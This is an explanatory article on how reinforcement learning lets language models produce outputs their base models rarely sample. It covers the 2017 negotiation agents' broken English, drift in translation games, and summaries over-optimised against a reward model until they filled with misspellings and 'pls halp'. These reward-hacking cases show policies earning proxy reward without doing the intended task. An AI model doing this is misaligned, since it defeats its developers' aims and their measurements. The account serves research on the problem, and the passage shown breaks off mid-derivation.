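# Evidence that reinforcement-learned policies produce outputs their base models almost never sample

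## What it means for a base model almost never to sample an output

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces outputs, a scoring rule rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated outputs more probable. Developers of large language models apply RL after pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text. Some models trained with RL write things that the pretrained model, or base model, would almost never have written given the same prompts. In other cases, the base model already wrote much the same thing, only less often. Telling these cases apart requires a definition of "almost never", and researchers use several that do not always agree.

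### Models as distributions over text

A language model takes a prompt and gives a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. A program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product with one factor per token. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

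log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here x is the prompt, π is the model, and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the output y. Natural logarithms give log-probabilities in nats, so an output with a log-probability 10 nats lower than another's is about 22,000 times less likely.

RL changes this distribution. The base model is the pretrained language model before any RL. The policy is the model in training, viewed as a distribution over outputs. The starting policy may be the base model or a version that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual loop. The policy writes complete answers to prompts from a dataset, each answer gets a single score, and the algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. GRPO, a common algorithm of this type, samples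 a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

The score is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for what the designers want. It can come from a reward model (a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer) or from another language model acting as judge. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program or an answer key. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high proxy reward without doing what the designers wanted.

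How rare an output is depends on which model is used for comparison. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) started all their runs from GPT-3 models that had already been fine-tuned for two epochs on human demonstrations. They measured distances from those fine-tuned models, so the distances don't include anything the fine-tuning changed. If a behaviour is very rare in the base model but already common in the fine-tuned model, RL did not make it common.

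### Why a tiny probability proves little

An ordinary 200-token text can have a probability of roughly 10⁻⁸⁷ under the base model. If the text averages 1 nat per token, equivalent to a probability of about 37% for each token, its total log-probability is −200 nats, which is a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻⁸⁷. Nobody will see the base model write any text of that length and average twice. A probability of 10⁻⁸⁷ before reinforcement learning therefore shows, by itself, only that the output was long.

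A researcher can judge how improbable a suspicious output is by comparing its log-probability per token with that of the base model's own outputs to the same prompt. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved that for long texts drawn from a model, this value settles close to minus the average entropy of the token distributions (entropy is the expected improbability of a draw, in nats or bits). Long outputs therefore fall in a "typical set", which is a vanishing fraction of all grammatical texts. If the base model's outputs average 1 nat of improbability per token and the suspicious one averages 4, the gap over 200 tokens is 600 nats, and length does not explain it.

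Averages can also hide a single very unlikely token. Suppose 199 tokens each have a negative log-probability of 1 nat and one token has a probability of one in a million, or 13.8 nats. The average is 1.06 nats per token, well within the ordinary spread, although the text contains a token that the base model would almost never sample at that point.

Exact strings are also seldom what anyone cares about. The useful quantity is the probability of a behaviour class, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that count as the same behaviour. A page that repeats one phrase can be more probable than any single page of good prose, but the model will still write good prose far more often because there are so many different pages of it. Similarly, there may be a million ways to write a program that exploits a given test, each with a negligible probability, and together they may make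 up several per cent of what the model writes.

Sums of this kind are hard to compute. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* when they estimated how likely Claude models were to give instructions for making dangerous substances. They could compute the probability of one fixed harmful sentence with only a single pass through the model, but that probability may be a poor guide to how often the model gives useful instructions in any wording. They could compute the probability of a single revealing keyword given the words leading up to it, which gives higher probabilities but assumes that an attacker can insert those words into the model's answer. Or they could sample many answers and check each for the keyword, which comes closest to measuring what they wanted to know but takes the most compute.

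Their work also shows that the chance of sampling a behaviour depends heavily on the prompt. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. Many queries had small but non-zero values, including ones that the models refused nearly every time, and the few queries with the largest values accounted for much of the risk. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. A behaviour that appears once in a million samples on average may appear once in ten on a handful of prompts, and if those prompts are in the training set, RL will sample it there.

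### The measures and their blind spots

For one output, the log-likelihood ratio is its log-probability under the trained policy minus its log-probability under the base model. Both models score the same string, so much of the effect of length cancels. But the ratio doesn't measure how often either model produces the output. If training raises a text's log-probability from −200 nats to −190, the text becomes about 22,000 times more likely but will still never appear in practice. A large ratio can also come from a narrower style alone. Suppose that after RL, a policy writes the same sort of answer in fewer ways, and its answers have a log-probability of −0.3 nats per token under the policy and −1 under the base model. Every 200-token answer it writes then has a log-likelihood ratio of 140 nats, although the base model would readily have written something equivalent.

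KL divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio over the trained policy's own outputs. Nobody can compute it exactly for two neural language models, because the average runs over infinitely many strings. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains this problem and offers a better estimate. The standard estimate averages the ratio over a sample of the policy's outputs. It is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative although the true value never is. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell replace the sampled token's ratio at each position with the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. They prove that this never increases the variance, and it gave much steadier estimates for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews.

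A large change in a rare behaviour can barely affect the KL divergence, however accurately it is estimated, because the KL is an average over all outputs. If a behaviour's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand and everything else stays in proportion, the KL divergence is about 0.006 nats, which few people reading a training log would notice. Gao and colleagues point out more generally that a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little to the KL, whereas other changes increase the KL without improving the reward. The KL is also asymmetric. It grows large when the policy favours outputs that the base model rarely samples, but it is only 0.69 nats if the policy drops outputs that made up half of the base model's probability and rescales the rest.

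If a behaviour has probability p under the base model and appears in every output of the trained policy, the policy's KL divergence from the base model is at least log(1/p). For a behaviour with a base probability of one in a million, that is 13.8 nats, so a smaller KL on a given prompt rules out the behaviour going from one in a million to every output on that prompt.

Researchers can also check the probability and rank that the base model gave to each token the policy chose. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and two RLVR-trained descendants, using the trained models' own answers to competition mathematics problems. The base and trained models showed almost no difference at more than 83% of positions for one descendant and more than 98% for the other. The run with the larger changes used a variant of GRPO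 called DAPO and no KL penalty. Even in that run, at the positions where the two models differed markedly, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, and only about 5% of those first choices had a base probability below 0.01.

That is good evidence that these runs mostly reordered plausible tokens. It is weaker evidence about whole outputs, because small shifts in token probability multiply. If fifty tokens each go from a probability of 0.3 to 0.9, the log-likelihood ratio is 55 nats, even though none of the tokens is rare. Token probabilities also depend on the preceding text. Once a text has repeated an odd word several times, the next repetition may be quite likely under the base model too, so its rank will look ordinary even if the base model would hardly ever have begun such an output.

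When a checker can mark outputs right or wrong, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent samples solves a problem. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.1%, pass@k is 0.1% for one sample and 63% for a thousand, so how capable the model looks depends heavily on k. Pass@k also ignores how a sample reached its answer, so a lucky guess after worthless reasoning counts as a full success. With enough samples, the model will eventually produce any answer that has non-zero probability.

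The simplest measure is to draw N samples from the base model and count how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour has probability p, all N samples miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e⁻ᵖᴺ and drops below 5% once pN exceeds 3. Zero hits in N samples therefore puts an upper bound of about 3/N on the rate, with 95% confidence. Zero hits in 1,000 samples is still compatible with a rate of 0.3%, at which a training run that draws a million samples would produce the behaviour about 3,000 times. A model's empirical support, the set of outputs it produces often enough to appear in a stated number of samples, also depends on that number, so an output outside the support at 1,000 samples may be inside it at 100,000. A zero count may also result from the decoding settings, because many set-ups discard the least likely tokens at each step.

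Counting samples is impractical when an output is rare enough. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ as too small to estimate by plain sampling. It studies a related problem, how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice. On that problem, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, got their best results from importance sampling, which searches for the rare cases and then corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces.

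### Selecting from a fixed distribution

Choosing among a model's samples and training the model with reinforcement learning can both produce higher-scoring outputs, but they treat rare outputs very differently. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws n samples from it, and keeps the one that scores highest.

Best-of-n can multiply the probability of a behaviour by at most n. The program can only return the behaviour if at least one of the n samples shows it, and the chance of that is no more than n times the chance for one sample. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution for the case where no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a sample from the model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then

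probability of y under best-of-n = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

The difference F(y) − F⁻(y) is the model's own probability of y. Factoring F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ gives that probability times a sum of n terms, none larger than 1, so the result is at most n times the model's probability, the same cap as before. The log-likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed log n nats, or 6.9 for n = 1,000.

A well-known formula gives the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about one nat below the cap when n is large. Gao and colleagues used it to calculate the KL in their experiments, which came to about 6 nats for 1,000 samples and about 10 for 60,000. Many papers state the formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the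 better output every time, so its KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when each output is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to contain a duplicate, as is normal for long texts with distinct scores. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to Rényi divergences, a family that runs from the average log-likelihood ratio to the largest one. Toward the largest ratio, the bound tends to log n, which agrees with the cap.

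### Reshaping the distribution

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it is under the base model, but RL changes the model itself and has no such limit. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as a search close to the initial policy, whereas each RL step modifies the policy from the previous step. In their runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

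With unlimited training, RL that maximizes only expected reward would end up putting all probability on the highest-scoring output, or spreading it over several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. The base model's probabilities do not affect which outputs the final policy produces.

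To hold the policy near its origin, developers often subtract a penalty. The objective becomes

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference model, usually the starting policy, and β sets the price of each nat of divergence. Treat π₀ as the base model for simplicity. The best policy for this objective has an exact form, and the derivation is short. Define a new distribution by multiplying each output's base probability by exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is its reward, and dividing by whatever constant Z makes the total equal 1:

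π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substitute this for the reward in the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, and what remains is

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) turned the rearranged equation into a training method in *Direct Preference Optimization*. At the optimum, an output's log-likelihood ratio is its reward divided by β, minus a constant for that prompt. Korbak and colleagues read the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Two outputs with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so within a rewarded behaviour class, the forms that the base model favoured remain the most likely.

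The exponential can make a very rare behaviour dominant. Suppose a behaviour has a base probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.05. The exponential multiplies the weight of each output that shows the behaviour by e²⁰, about 485 million. Together, these outputs then have a weight of about 485, against about 1 for everything else, so their share at the optimum is 485/486, or 99.8%. Best-of-1,000 on the base model yields the behaviour about 0.1% of the time, and making it more likely than not would take about 690,000 samples per prompt.

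| Base probability of the behaviour | Best-of-1,000 | Optimum of KL-penalised RL (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10³ | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10⁶ | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10⁹ | 0.0001% | 33% |
| 1 in 10¹² | 0.0000001% | 0.05% |

A behaviour can still be too rare for training to make it common. In the last row, the base probability is one in 10¹², and even a factor of 485 million raises it only to about 0.05%. This is because training penalises divergence from the base model. Making a one-in-a-million behaviour universal requires 13.8 nats of divergence. At 0.05 per nat, the penalty is 0.69, less than the reward of 1. For a one-in-10¹² behaviour, the divergence is 27.6 nats and the penalty is 1.38, more than the reward. The break-even point is a base probability of e⁻²⁰, about one in 485 million, at which the trained policy produces the behaviour in half its outputs.

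These figures are very sensitive to β. Doubling it to 0.1 reduces the one-in-a-million behaviour from 99.8% of outputs to about 2%. Without the penalty, as in the DAPO run in *Sparse but Critical*, the optimum is 100% for any behaviour that alone earns the top reward and has a nonzero base probability. Readers therefore can't tell what a claim that RL "stays close to the base model" rules out unless they know the reward scale and the penalty.

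All of this describes the target of training, and a real run may stop far short of it. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and note that a network of the given design may not be able to represent the target. The more immediate obstacle is that on-policy RL, as Lambert explains, learns from outputs that the current policy already gives non-negligible probability. If a run draws 100,000 samples while the behaviour's probability stays at one in a million, the chance that it appears at all is under 10%. If it never appears, it is never scored or directly reinforced, and training cannot reach the formula's 99.8% unless reinforcing a more common output happens to raise the rare one's probability.

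## Negotiating agents whose English broke down

In 2017, researchers at Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology trained software agents to bargain with each other in English. In some experiments, the agents' English broke down into repeated fragments, and this became the first widely known case of RL moving a language model away from human text. The researchers did not measure how improbable those fragments had been before training. Two later groups produced the same kind of breakdown in translation systems, where they could measure it.

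### The bargaining game

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) showed two agents the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls and had them negotiate a split in conversation. Each agent had private point values for the items, adding up to 10 for the whole pool, and the researchers chose the values so that the agents could never both get the full 10. Afterwards, each agent separately stated the split it had agreed to. Each scored the value of its share if the two statements matched, and both scored zero if they conflicted.

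The starting policy was a small recurrent network trained only to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. When copies of it negotiated with each other, 76% of their messages appeared word for word in the training data. Broken fragments were therefore probably very rare before reinforcement learning, though nobody published a count.

The researchers then trained the agent with REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm. It raised the probability of the words the agent had used in conversations that scored above the running average and lowered it for the rest. The score depended only on the deal, so a clumsy message scored as well as a fluent one if it led to the same split.

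When the researchers updated both agents in this way, the language diverged from human English. They report this in one sentence of their paper and give no example. The exchange that became famous comes from a press article, Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), which first ran in The Atlantic. One agent, Bob, wrote "i can i i everything else" and a row of full stops. The other, Alice, wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me" and kept repeating "to me" for about twenty words, stopping on an unfinished "to". Messages in the human dialogues averaged 7.6 words. The broken-off ending suggests that the agent had stopped producing the token that ends a turn, so a length limit cut the message short. Alice's later messages were almost identical.

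It is unclear how much these messages meant. A Facebook spokesperson told the article's author that such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal, but did not say how often. In *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026), the journalist Jeremy Kahn treats the messages as an efficient shorthand in which a repeated "i" stood for a number of items. The linguist Mark Liberman was more sceptical in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*. He compared the exchange to Google Translate's output when people fed it nonsense, and doubted that it had the word and sentence structure of a human language. A few successful deals are weak evidence for the shorthand reading, since two agents can also reach deals by falling into a habitual split. A better test would be to change the number of "i"s and see whether the split changed, but nobody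 has published one.

### How the researchers kept the English, and what the press reported

Lewis and colleagues made two changes. They froze the partner, so the learning agent always talked to the original model trained to imitate human negotiators. They also ran one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four RL updates.

The resulting agent averaged 7.1 points against 4.2 for the supervised agent, whereas two supervised agents had scored about 5.5 each. Its perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so this is a change of about 0.07 nats per token. The agent still gave human messages nearly as much probability as before, but this is weak evidence about any odd messages it might have added. Live tests provide more direct evidence, since few of the people who negotiated with the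 agents seemed to notice that they were talking to software.

The researchers changed the agents' training because they wanted agents that could talk to people, not out of alarm, and they described the change in the paper they published in June 2017. By the end of July, some news outlets had begun to report that Facebook had shut the agents down. According to Kahn, the Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected other examples, including an Australian broadcaster that spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, objected that changing an experiment's parameters is not the same as unplugging it, as Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017) reported. The writer of a Fast Company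 article that had helped to spread the exchange told the fact-checking site BOOM that, as he understood it, Facebook had reprogrammed the agents.

The phrase about inventing a language came from Facebook, which wrote when announcing the work that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". Nothing in the research suggests that the agents were hiding anything.

### Why nothing held the wording in place

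"There was no reward to sticking to English language," Batra told Fast Company, as quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*. If a fluent request for the balls and a garbled one lead to the same split, both have the same expected reward. If the garbled version happens to turn up in a few good conversations, REINFORCE makes it more probable, so the agent samples it more often and it has more chances to be reinforced.

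Keeping the partner frozen limits this drift from English. The partner learned from human dialogues, so it is likely to misinterpret a garbled message, and the agent loses points if the two final statements then conflict. A partner that is also learning can adapt to garbled messages, which removes the penalty. This explanation fits what Lewis and colleagues saw, although they did not test it separately.

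### Measuring the drift

Negotiation is a poor setting for measuring drift because there is no correct wording to compare a message with. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) used translation instead. One agent read a French image caption and wrote an English message, and another read only the English and produced the German caption. Policy-gradient RL trained the English-writing agent, with the log-probability its partner assigned to the correct German as the reward. The partner learned at the same time by ordinary supervised training. Both agents started as competent translators, trained on a different set of texts.

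Because the captions also existed in English, the researchers could score both the English messages and the German output with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how much a translation's word sequences overlap with a reference. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. One message described a man "watching on the table table table table table table", yet the German output was still a good sentence about a man looking at a table. In one run, the agent used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development examples whose reference contained "child". None of the training data linked the two words, so the pretrained agent had probably almost never made that substitution.

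The English-writing agent probably learned to use "punk" through its partner's training. If the agent happens to write "punk" when the caption is about a child, supervised training makes the partner more likely to translate the word as *Kind*, the German for child. The next "punk" then receives a higher reward than the first, so the agent writes it more often.

Lee and colleagues tried adding two terms to the reward. The first was the message's log-probability under a separate English language model. When that model was trained on image captions, the English score recovered to 25.05 and the German score rose to 27.66. The second term rewarded messages that helped a separate network pick out the right image, and using both terms raised the scores to 26.24 and 27.86. Messages trained with only the language-model reward were slightly more probable under a language model than those trained with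 both, but they matched the reference English less well and contained far too many quotation marks, which are common in the text that such models learn from.

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeated the translation game, replacing policy-gradient RL with the Gumbel-softmax estimator, which passes the partner's error back through the sampled words. The English still drifted, which suggests that the objective causes the drift more than the algorithm does. They also measured the average negative log-likelihood of the English messages under a separate language model trained on captions, where a higher value means less probable text.

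| Training | German BLEU (the task) | English BLEU | Negative log-likelihood of the English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 |
| English-writing agent frozen | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 |
| Both agents trained, no constraint | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 |
| Same, with a cap on message length | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 |
| Supervised loss on human text mixed in | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 |
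| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 |

If the last column is in nats per token, as is usual, the typical token of an unconstrained message became about 17 times less probable, a difference of 34 nats over a 12-token caption. A third model scored the messages, so this difference is not a log-likelihood ratio against the starting policy. Longer messages don't explain the drop, because the comparison is per token. Some messages contained strings such as "acacgame", which the agent had assembled from pieces of words.

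The length cap improved the English much less than the gain in BLEU implies. It removed the repetitive tails that lower BLEU, but the remaining text was almost as improbable as before. The two remedies that lasted both repeatedly pulled the agent back toward well-formed text. One adds a supervised loss on human translations to the task loss, which is close to what Lewis and colleagues had done. The other, seeded iterated learning, needs no further human text. It trains a copy of the agents on the task for a while, then briefly trains the original to imitate messages the copy writes. The original tends to pick up the regular patterns in those messages and miss the oddities. When Lu and colleagues switched from this procedure back to ordinary task training partway through, the English deteriorated quickly, even after 60,000 steps without drift.

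### Drift that pays and drift that goes unpunished

Agents' wording can drift from ordinary English because the odd wording gets a higher reward, or because both get the same reward and nothing else in training favors ordinary wording. Forcing the agents back to ordinary wording and checking whether the reward falls would distinguish the two cases.

In the translation games, the task score rose. Lee and colleagues' system scored 22.37 on the German task with the English-writing agent frozen, so about three quarters of the improvement required no change in the English. Their constrained agents then beat the unconstrained one by about 3 points. Most of the breakdown therefore didn't lower the score, though some of it probably did. Training the English-writing agent was still useful, since Lu and colleagues scored about 6 points lower with it frozen than with their best method, but the agent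 could improve while writing English as good as before. Too strong a constraint also lowered the German score, which dropped to 24.64 when they gave the supervised loss five times the weight.

Nobody published the scores of the 2017 agents whose English broke down alongside those of the agents that kept it, so there is no direct test of whether the drift was rewarded. Kahn writes that the agents found a private language because it was the most efficient way to negotiate. If so, the drift was rewarded, but Batra's remark supports only the weaker claim that English earned nothing extra. *Deal or No Deal?* contains a good candidate for rewarded drift, in fluent English. Some agents opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that these phrases usually came at the end of the human dialogues and partners seldom bargained further, so the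 agents' training and planning favoured them as a way to get an offer accepted. Human partners found this frustrating.

A KL penalty affects these two kinds of drift differently. At the penalised optimum, equally rewarded outputs keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, so even a small penalty removes drift that doesn't affect the reward. Rewarded drift survives if it increases the reward by more than it increases the penalty. In practice, the choice of reference model and the training method also matter. Lu and colleagues tried a KL penalty towards their caption model, and both the English and the German were worse than with no penalty. They blamed the part of the penalty that encourages varied output.

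In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) formally analyzed unpenalized drift in models that write out their reasoning before an answer, where drift has also appeared in recent systems. They proved that if only the answer earns reward, the text before it can move arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the reward, whereas supervised training on a fixed dataset sets a finite limit on drift. They also proved that any cap on drift lowers the highest reachable reward, but this doesn't show that strange wording increases reward. Their measure of drift is the KL divergence from human language to the model, which grows whenever the model stops writing things that people write, including wrong answers. By this definition, a model that always gave the correct answer in perfect English would have infinite drift.

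Sullivan and Koller's experiments are more informative about wording. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, with five random seeds for each method, and tested how well other models could guess the answer from part of the written working. For two of the three, the working was harder to follow after RL than after supervised training. Separate RL runs of those two models were also worse at following each other's working than separate supervised runs were. Drift that the reward doesn't penalize would produce that pattern because its direction is random, whereas a reward for one particular wording would tend to move every run in the same direction. Sullivan and Koller exclude cases where the strange text itself scores well, such as a model that repeats a single token because a sentiment classifier rates the repetition highly.

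## Summaries written to please a learned reward model

In the bargaining and translation games, a message earned reward only through what the partner did with it. A learned reward model scores the text itself, so a strange phrase can earn reward directly. The best-measured early example comes from OpenAI, where researchers in 2020 trained models to summarise Reddit posts and deliberately over-optimised some of them against the reward model. One model, at a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting policy, produced misspelt pleas for help as summaries.

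### How a reward model gets its scores

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by giving it a final layer that outputs a single number. People compare answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the network to give the preferred answer the higher number. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this by minimising the average of

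−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the post, y₁ is the summary the person preferred, y₂ is the other summary, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 2 means a predicted 88% chance that a person will choose the higher-scoring summary. Only differences affect the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the summaries that the posts' authors wrote.

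This loss ties the scores to human judgement only on texts like the ones people compared. On other texts the network extrapolates, and nothing in its training corrects a bad extrapolation. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model may learn to keep raising the score with length, even after extra length has stopped helping. RL makes such errors harmful because it moves the policy towards high-scoring texts, including those the reward model overrates.

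### Cheerful gibberish and a sign error

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried RL with nothing to keep the policy close to its starting model, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on books. The policy's task was to continue a passage of fiction for 24 tokens. In one experiment, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced human raters, and the reward was the log odds that the text was positive.

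The starting policy continued the passages with ordinary fiction. After RL without a KL penalty, the policy followed three unrelated passages with the same line, which began "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, produced more varied gibberish with about the same score. When human raters supplied the comparisons and a penalty held the KL near 10 nats, the continuations stayed fluent. Raters preferred them 88% of the time over those from the starting policy.

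In the same project, a code change introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, which trained a model towards the text that raters liked least. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write badly rated continuations while staying close to natural language. Raters had been instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the passage it was continuing was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

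Explicit continuations were probably not extremely rare before that run. If the run kept to the KL of 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set for this task, the starting probability of an explicit continuation was at least e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000, for a typical passage. Making a rarer behaviour appear in every output would have required a larger KL.

Their summarisation models already copied from the source fairly often before RL, and RL made them copy much more. The pretrained model began its summary with the first three words of the source for 1.3% of Reddit posts and 10.4% of news articles. After RL, the rates were 28.3% and 77.6%. Raters preferred these largely copied summaries to human-written ones, 96% of the time for Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model had correctly learned how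 the raters judged summaries, but the raters were not judging them as the researchers intended.

### Summaries 250 nats from the starting policy

Stiennon and colleagues started from GPT-3-style models they had fine-tuned on Reddit summaries and measured KL from those models. With β at 0.05, the final KL was 18 nats for the 1.3-billion-parameter policy and 14 nats for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only by imitation.

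"Learning to summarize from human feedback" tested how far policies could be optimised against a reward model by training a series of them against an earlier version of it, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Human ratings of the summaries rose at first, then fell with more optimisation while the reward model still predicted improvement. Eventually, higher reward model scores went with lower human ratings.

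"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" prints samples from a policy at a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised baseline. For a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Many of the other summaries ended in "pls halp", and odd forms such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise" recurred in summaries of unrelated posts. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

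These outputs were extremely improbable under the starting policy. Because no log-probability can exceed zero, a KL of 250 nats means that the starting policy gave these summaries an average log-probability of −250 nats or lower. At roughly 50 tokens per summary, that averages at least 5 nats per token, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 150 or lower. A policy that only narrowed its range of ordinary summaries could not reach this KL, because its KL per token could not exceed the average negative log-probability of ordinary tokens under the starting policy, which tends to be nearer 1 or 2 nats.

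Other tests suggest that the pleas for help came from biases in the reward models. Stiennon and colleagues took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time, and the larger model did so only about a quarter of the time. Both models also tended to score longer summaries higher. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model scored the edit higher 66% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time. A policy strongly optimised against these models would probably exaggerate both tendencies, and the printed summaries are long and full of requests for help.

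### Measuring the decline with a second reward model

Human ratings are too expensive for tracing the whole rise and fall under many conditions, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. This set-up measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but it leaves out any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want.

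They defined the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two simple curves fitted the gold score. Each curve has a coefficient α for the early gain and a coefficient β for the later loss, and both coefficients differ between the two methods. This β is not the one that sets a KL penalty. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

| | Best-of-n | RL |
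|---|---|---|
| Gold score at distance d | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The RL curve is less reliable near the origin, where its formula gives an infinite slope, which no real run could have.

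Larger proxies had smaller β coefficients, so policies could move further before the gold score began to fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a better position. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about as large.

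Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score can't fully explain the decline in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus such noise, and the gold score were also normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score would raise the gold score by a fixed fraction of the proxy's gain and never lower it. That fraction is the gold score's variance divided by the sum of the gold score's variance and the noise's variance, so with equal variances, half of the apparent improvement would be real. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to the proxy's failures on texts outside its training distribution.

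Collecting new comparisons during training should reduce those failures, because the reward model then learns from texts that the policy has begun to write. If developers divide a run of total distance d into k equal stages and retrain the proxy before each one, the RL formula gives a gain of (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) per stage. The total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

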